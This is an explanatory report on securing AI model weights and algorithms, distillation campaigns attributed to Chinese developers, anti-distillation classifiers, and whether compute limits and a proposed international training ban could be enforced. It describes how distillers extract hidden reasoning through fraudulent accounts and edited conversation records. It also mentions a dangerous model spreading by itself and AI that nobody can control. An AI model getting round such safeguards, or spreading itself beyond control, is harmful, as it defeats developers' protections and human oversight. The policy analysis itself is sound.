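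The size of the weights helps defenders because limiting the rate at which data leaves a cluster can make theft slow. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out. At four bytes per token, the cluster could still send text to about 5,000 users at 50 tokens a second each. A service with 100 times as many users would need a limit 100 times higher, and the file could then leave in under three hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and harm legitimate use.

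SL4 also relies on confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip processes it. The experts overwhelmingly supported this as a next step, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The first revision of a more detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in 2026.

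The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer has to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The levels are therefore based on informed judgement, not measured rates of successful attack. RAND also did not specify which models need which level.

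### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that require stronger safeguards, including security, for models with more dangerous capabilities. A year later, RAND found that such policies still lacked concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

Anthropic announced more specific security measures when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They were aimed mainly at non-state attackers and included early limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. RAND lists approval by several people under SL3 and hardware-enforced limits under SL4.

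These announcements don't establish how secure a company is overall. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but expected this to become less common. A company that keeps weights on laptops falls short of SL2, which requires them to stay on servers. The speaker could give only a personal estimate of the current situation, because companies don't publish this information.

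In another report, RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards. It found that a successful system needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. California's law is weak on verification because legislators dropped independent audits from it. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require audits and reports of stolen weights.

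### Methods that fit in a conversation

A thief who obtains a training method still needs the compute for a training run, so limits on compute continue to matter. But the method makes each of the thief's chips more useful. If it makes training ten times as efficient, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader by stealing the method, provided their other methods were equally good. The rival could also use the method again for its next model.

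Methods are harder to guard than weights. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a terabyte of weights is difficult to move unnoticed, but a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can convey an important idea. Many more employees also need to know a method than need to copy the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt RAND's five security levels to this problem. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only the parts of a method that their work requires. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company practice, and the third adds formal classification and separate networks. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need government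 support.

Even perfect secrecy might not protect a method for long, because rivals can learn from a product announcement that the idea works. Ho gives a second-hand account that Anthropic reproduced reasoning training about two weeks after OpenAI announced it, which suggests that a skilled competitor may need very little information. A developer gains little from forbidding its researchers to talk to one another if it can't keep an idea secret for more than a few weeks.

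### The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

Distillation requires no break-in because it trains a new model on answers that the original model's developer provides to users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
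|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of computers and other tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

The average account made only about 700 exchanges, as an ordinary customer might. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the three companies through network addresses, account data and information from industry partners. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

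Claude's outputs could have helped MiniMax much more than DeepSeek. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, over five times the number of exchanges it allegedly had with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Nathan Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. The figures cover only Claude, so each company may have taken more from other models.

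Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because copying on this scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because learning from the copied outputs takes little compute. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 37 billion weights at a time would need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to learn from 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train R1. A developer needs chips mainly to train the model it starts from and to run the reinforcement learning that follows.

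American officials soon made similar accusations. In July, White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

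In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the allegation about Fable 5 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' work, which goes further than Epoch AI's estimate that distillation cuts compute several-fold but probably not tenfold.

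In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce said the distillation accusations "lack any actual evidence". It called them a double standard because the practice is widespread in both countries and American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The ministry also pointed out how soon Chinese models follow American ones. But a short interval doesn't rule out distillation if a developer can switch to distilling a new model within a day, as MiniMax allegedly did.

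Distillation is not illegal, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. Anthropic's complaint is based on its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. The US government could still punish the companies by adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so over distillation by October 2026.

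### Defences against distillation

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, the working that Claude writes before its answer.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language account by 许, describes Anthropic's three layers of defence. New customers can no longer edit the record of a conversation with some of the latest models, which removes one way to extract the protected reasoning. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, blocks attempts to extract it. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

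In Anthropic's own test, showing only summaries of a model's reasoning made distillation less effective but did not prevent it. A model distilled from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while one distilled from summaries still scored 71.8%.

The difference between a 90% and a 99% reduction also matters. A 90% reduction would leave MiniMax with 10 billion of its 100 billion tokens, more than twice what DeepSeek used to distil R1. A 99% reduction would leave it with one billion, which might not be enough to teach the same range of skills.

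Some evidence suggests that the defences slow followers down. One person familiar with Z.ai's plans told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion weights. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a 750-billion-weight model, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, when the model was 64 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index, compared with 95 for Kimi K3. The lag hadn't visibly grown, but this doesn't show that the defences failed, because Moonshot may have collected its data earlier.

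A developer that blocks distillers loses paying customers. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens. If other companies don't do the same, distillers can switch to a model with weaker protection. They can also use an open-weight model, whose developer can't stop them by closing their accounts.

Defenses against distillation also burden legitimate users. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, but customers still pay for those requests, and some developers have had to rewrite their software. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could make copied data less valuable, but a wrongly suspected researcher or customer might rely on a worse answer without knowing it.

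### Whether a few months are worth the cost

If open-weight models catch up within three to eight months, a developer might reasonably object to spending heavily and slowing its own researchers to protect its weights from theft for that long. The weights also lose value quickly, because matching a given model gets several times cheaper each year.

This objection is a good one for most commercial abilities, and RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that anyone can download. The objection is less persuasive for a model that can do serious harm. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up usually start from a model's release, but a thief can take the weights earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If open-weight models catch up six months after release, someone who stole such a model on the day training ended would have it about thirteen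 months before the public could download an equivalent.

Defenders are also supposed to use those months to prepare. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview, the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders would have ended, possibly without anyone noticing. A thief who isn't caught can use the same weakness to steal the next model, so a single weakness could remove the lead for years.

The benefit of security depends on who would steal the model. Criminals who could never train a frontier model would gain the developer's whole lead, and SL3 is meant to stop them. That makes SL3 easy to justify for any closed frontier model with dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states, some of which can train models not far behind the leaders. Such a state gains less time from a theft, but it has the chips to run many copies of the model. The case for SL5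 depends on how much damage a state could do with several extra months, which is much harder to judge.

If the strongest security measures take years to build, a developer that starts work after a worrying test result will finish long after open-weight models have caught up. Developers may therefore have to invest before they know whether the danger is real, and the investment will protect them only against theft, since a rival could still reach the same capability through its own training.

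Strong security also makes research harder. Outside experts need deeper access than customers get to examine or modify a model's internal workings, but many security experts want fewer people near the weights. RAND thinks carefully restricted software can ease this conflict by letting people work with the weights without being able to copy them. Access to hidden reasoning is harder to replace, because the record that a distiller wants to copy is also useful to outside researchers checking how a model reached its answer.

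## How long compute controls could remain workable

Governments can control a capability through compute only while it requires more chips than someone could hide. Each year, better software lowers the number required. Smuggling and ordinary sales also spread chips to places where governments would struggle to find them.

Cheaper training matters most to a government that wants to stop everyone from training a certain kind of model, because the government fails if it misses a single developer. Most work on how long compute controls can last is about this kind of prevention, which is much harder than overseeing the leading developers.

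### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want nobody to build AI far smarter than humans until someone knows how to make it safe.

The argument assumes that governments ban training above a compute limit, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, and track every new chip. It also assumes that they restrict research that would undermine the limit, and that inspectors check that rival countries comply. People could still run existing models. If someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could help build a dangerous successor.

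Barnett describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose this option and judges how easily they could undo each.

| What goes wrong | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | | Too many existing chips are untracked; new production escapes tracking | Owners defeat the monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new methods, including heavy use of inference | Distributed training; research limits fail | |
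| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI; world politics changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; enforcement is weak |

The pathways Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Governments could in principle still collect chips, though only with great political effort. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett gives no dates or probabilities for them.

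Barnett argues that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He therefore recommends acting early. This uncertainty is a good reason to take cheap precautions, but it doesn't show how close the point is, and governments could have decades left or already be too late.

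### The proposed ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would create such a system. The United States and China would lead it, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that ran it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

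| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
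| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The ban's compute threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ban's threshold by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms could reduce that amount.

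The draft would stop some fairly small teams. In August 2026 Marin, a project that publishes its code, data and results as it works, began training a model with 535 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. According to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the team had ten full-time staff. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026) puts the planned compute at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the proposed limit. The run was due to take about three months on eleven Nvidia server racks. Each rack has 72 chips, so even one would exceed the limit for an unmonitored cluster.

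The draft permits people to run existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. Anyone can now download much stronger models. An agreement signed today would therefore start with more dangerous models already publicly available, and might need to control inference as well.

### What sixteen chips can do in a year

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, sixteen of them would perform

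16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

in a year. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP needs 500 times as much. If software efficiency improves s-fold a year, the gap closes after

ln(500) ÷ ln(s) years.

That gives 5.7 years at 3-fold annual algorithmic progress, 2.7 years at 10-fold and 1.5 years at 60-fold, the high estimate from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. The owner would then need another year to complete the run.

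Larger clusters close the gap sooner but are easier to find. The table combines the same calculation with Scher and colleagues' rough judgements about detection.

| H100s | Can governments find the cluster? | FLOP in a year | Years until it can match a 10^26 run (3-fold / 10-fold / 60-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Challenging | 2 × 10^23 | 5.7 / 2.7 / 1.5 |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.0 / 1.9 / 1.1 |
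| 1,000 | Unclear | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.9 / 0.9 / 0.5 |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1.2 × 10^26 | Already can |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is therefore a more urgent problem than a legal cluster of 16. Governments may not be able to find the hidden cluster, and at the central rate of 10-fold, it could begin a comparable training run in less than a year.

The results don't depend much on the assumed speed of the chips. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues do, makes the cluster 2.5 times as fast but shortens the wait only from 5.7 years to 4.8. The amount of compute the dangerous capability first requires matters more. If it is 10^27 FLOP, the wait grows by 2.1 years when the required compute falls 3-fold a year, and by one year when it falls 10-fold. Faster chips would not help someone who obeys the limit, because the limit is measured in H100-equivalents.

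The calculation also assumes that the owner can get the necessary data and methods, that progress continues at a steady rate, and that small runs benefit as much as large ones. Small runs may benefit less. In Forethought's figures, the gain is 155-fold for runs of 10^18 FLOP and 21,400-fold for the largest runs, which makes the smaller gain about half the larger one on a logarithmic scale. If our sixteen-chip cluster also got half the benefit on that scale, a 10-fold improvement for large developers would be about a 3.2-fold improvement for the cluster's owner, and all the waiting times would double.

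| Yearly gain for large developers | Wait with the full gain | Wait with half the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 11.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |

Doubling is probably too much. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform 200,000 times as many operations as the small runs in Forethought's comparison, so they should be able to use more of the improvements. Hall reports that at about 10^23 FLOP, half of what the sixteen H100s could do in a year, Marin's mixture-of-experts design trained 3.6 times as fast in practice as the team's earlier design. Mixture-of-experts was already well known, so the result shows that smaller developers can adopt existing improvements, but it doesn't show that new ones will keep arriving at this rate.

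Monitoring technology may not be ready in time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips that can securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The total of five and a half to eight years is about as long as the sixteen-chip cluster needs at the slowest rate of progress, and much longer than it needs at the 10-fold rate. Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors inside data centres, and think engineers could add monitoring to existing chips within one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

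### Training spread across many sites

A developer could also combine many small clusters. The draft agreement treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to notice it.

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every batch of examples. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way over typical home connections. DiLoCo avoids most of the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them.

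Spreading a training run across multiple sites wastes some compute. Using eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at a single site.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train over the internet without central control. As an example of the first, Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In separate tests, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also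 gives simulated results for up to 2.4 million chips, but the real experiments used only about a thousand.

This helps companies cope with broken chips and use spare capacity more than it helps anyone hide. Each of a large company's sites would still be a big data centre.

Community projects are harder to supervise but much smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens with computers whose owners could join or leave at any time. An automatic check tested whether each contribution improved the model. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 from 2023, but did worse on several other tests.

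Assuming six operations per weight for each token, the run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is half the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, but only about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which count as slightly more than 16 H100-equivalents, so the draft agreement would already have covered each cluster. Participants could avoid this by using fewer chips each.

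Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs distributed over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. It still thinks distributed runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

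A network that never reaches the frontier could still defeat a ban on a fixed capability. With software improving 10-fold a year, a network the size of Folding@home could match a 10^26 run after about eight months, or after a year and a half if distributing the work took six times the compute. A network that recruited thousands of strangers would be hard to keep secret, but a few groups with several hundred chips each would be harder to spot. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces, though a skilled group might disguise it.

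### Why the agreement would restrict research

Like a training threshold, the limit on cluster size would have to keep falling as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year, a limit of 16 chips would fall to a single chip in two and a half years, or in 14 months if it grew 10-fold a year. After that, governments would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

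Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, and the agreement would then fail even if everyone obeyed the training limits.

The draft would therefore restrict research into more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, distributed training, and better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

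Inspectors would interview researchers, check where they worked and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. But far more people could contribute to AI research, since about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge. A small group working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers might leave little for inspectors to find.

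The historical precedents are mixed. American law treats some nuclear weapons information as secret as soon as anyone produces it, even outside government, although the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. Biologists agreed in 1975 not to perform certain dangerous genetic experiments, but the attempt to restrict RSA encryption failed.

Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. A few people with enough chips might then do the work of a large team that inspectors could have noticed.

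### Keeping watch on the leaders

Compute could remain a good way to oversee the leading developers long after it can no longer prevent a capability. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that they will build multi-gigawatt sites before spreading training runs across distant ones. Serving hundreds of millions of users also takes many chips, wherever a company trained the model.

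Barnett accepts that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but argues that the absolute number of untracked chips is what matters. That is right if the goal is prevention. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025. If governments tracked 99% of them, the remaining 157,000 could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under three weeks at 40% of peak speed, provided someone could gather and connect them. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is more than four times that number.

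The share of compute that a government can see matters more for overseeing the leading AI companies. A government that can see 99% of the world's AI compute would probably know about every company able to outspend the others, and could require reports, tests and better security from them.

### Whether restraint is worth its cost

Governments that could enforce a ban might still decide that its drawbacks are too great. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, hurt investors and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. Governments could also misuse the power to track researchers and control computing, but Scher and colleagues argue that a few people in control of superintelligent AI would threaten freedom more.

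Toner and others would rather adapt to the spread of capabilities. Like Pilz and colleagues, Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can always keep up, and they add that attackers may have the advantage for a time even where defenders eventually win. These concerns support delaying certain capabilities, but they aren't enough to justify halting all general AI progress for decades.

Their case for a long halt depends mainly on the danger of AI that nobody can control, which Toner's argument leaves out. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, or expects researchers to learn to control AI during ordinary development, could accept every calculation about chips and still reject the agreement.

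Barnett's preparations would be much less burdensome than a halt. They include finding existing chips, keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that would probably refuse inspections, and steering small buyers towards cloud computing instead of selling them chips. Steering buyers to the cloud would still make universities and small companies somewhat less independent, because they would have to rely on a few cloud companies for access.
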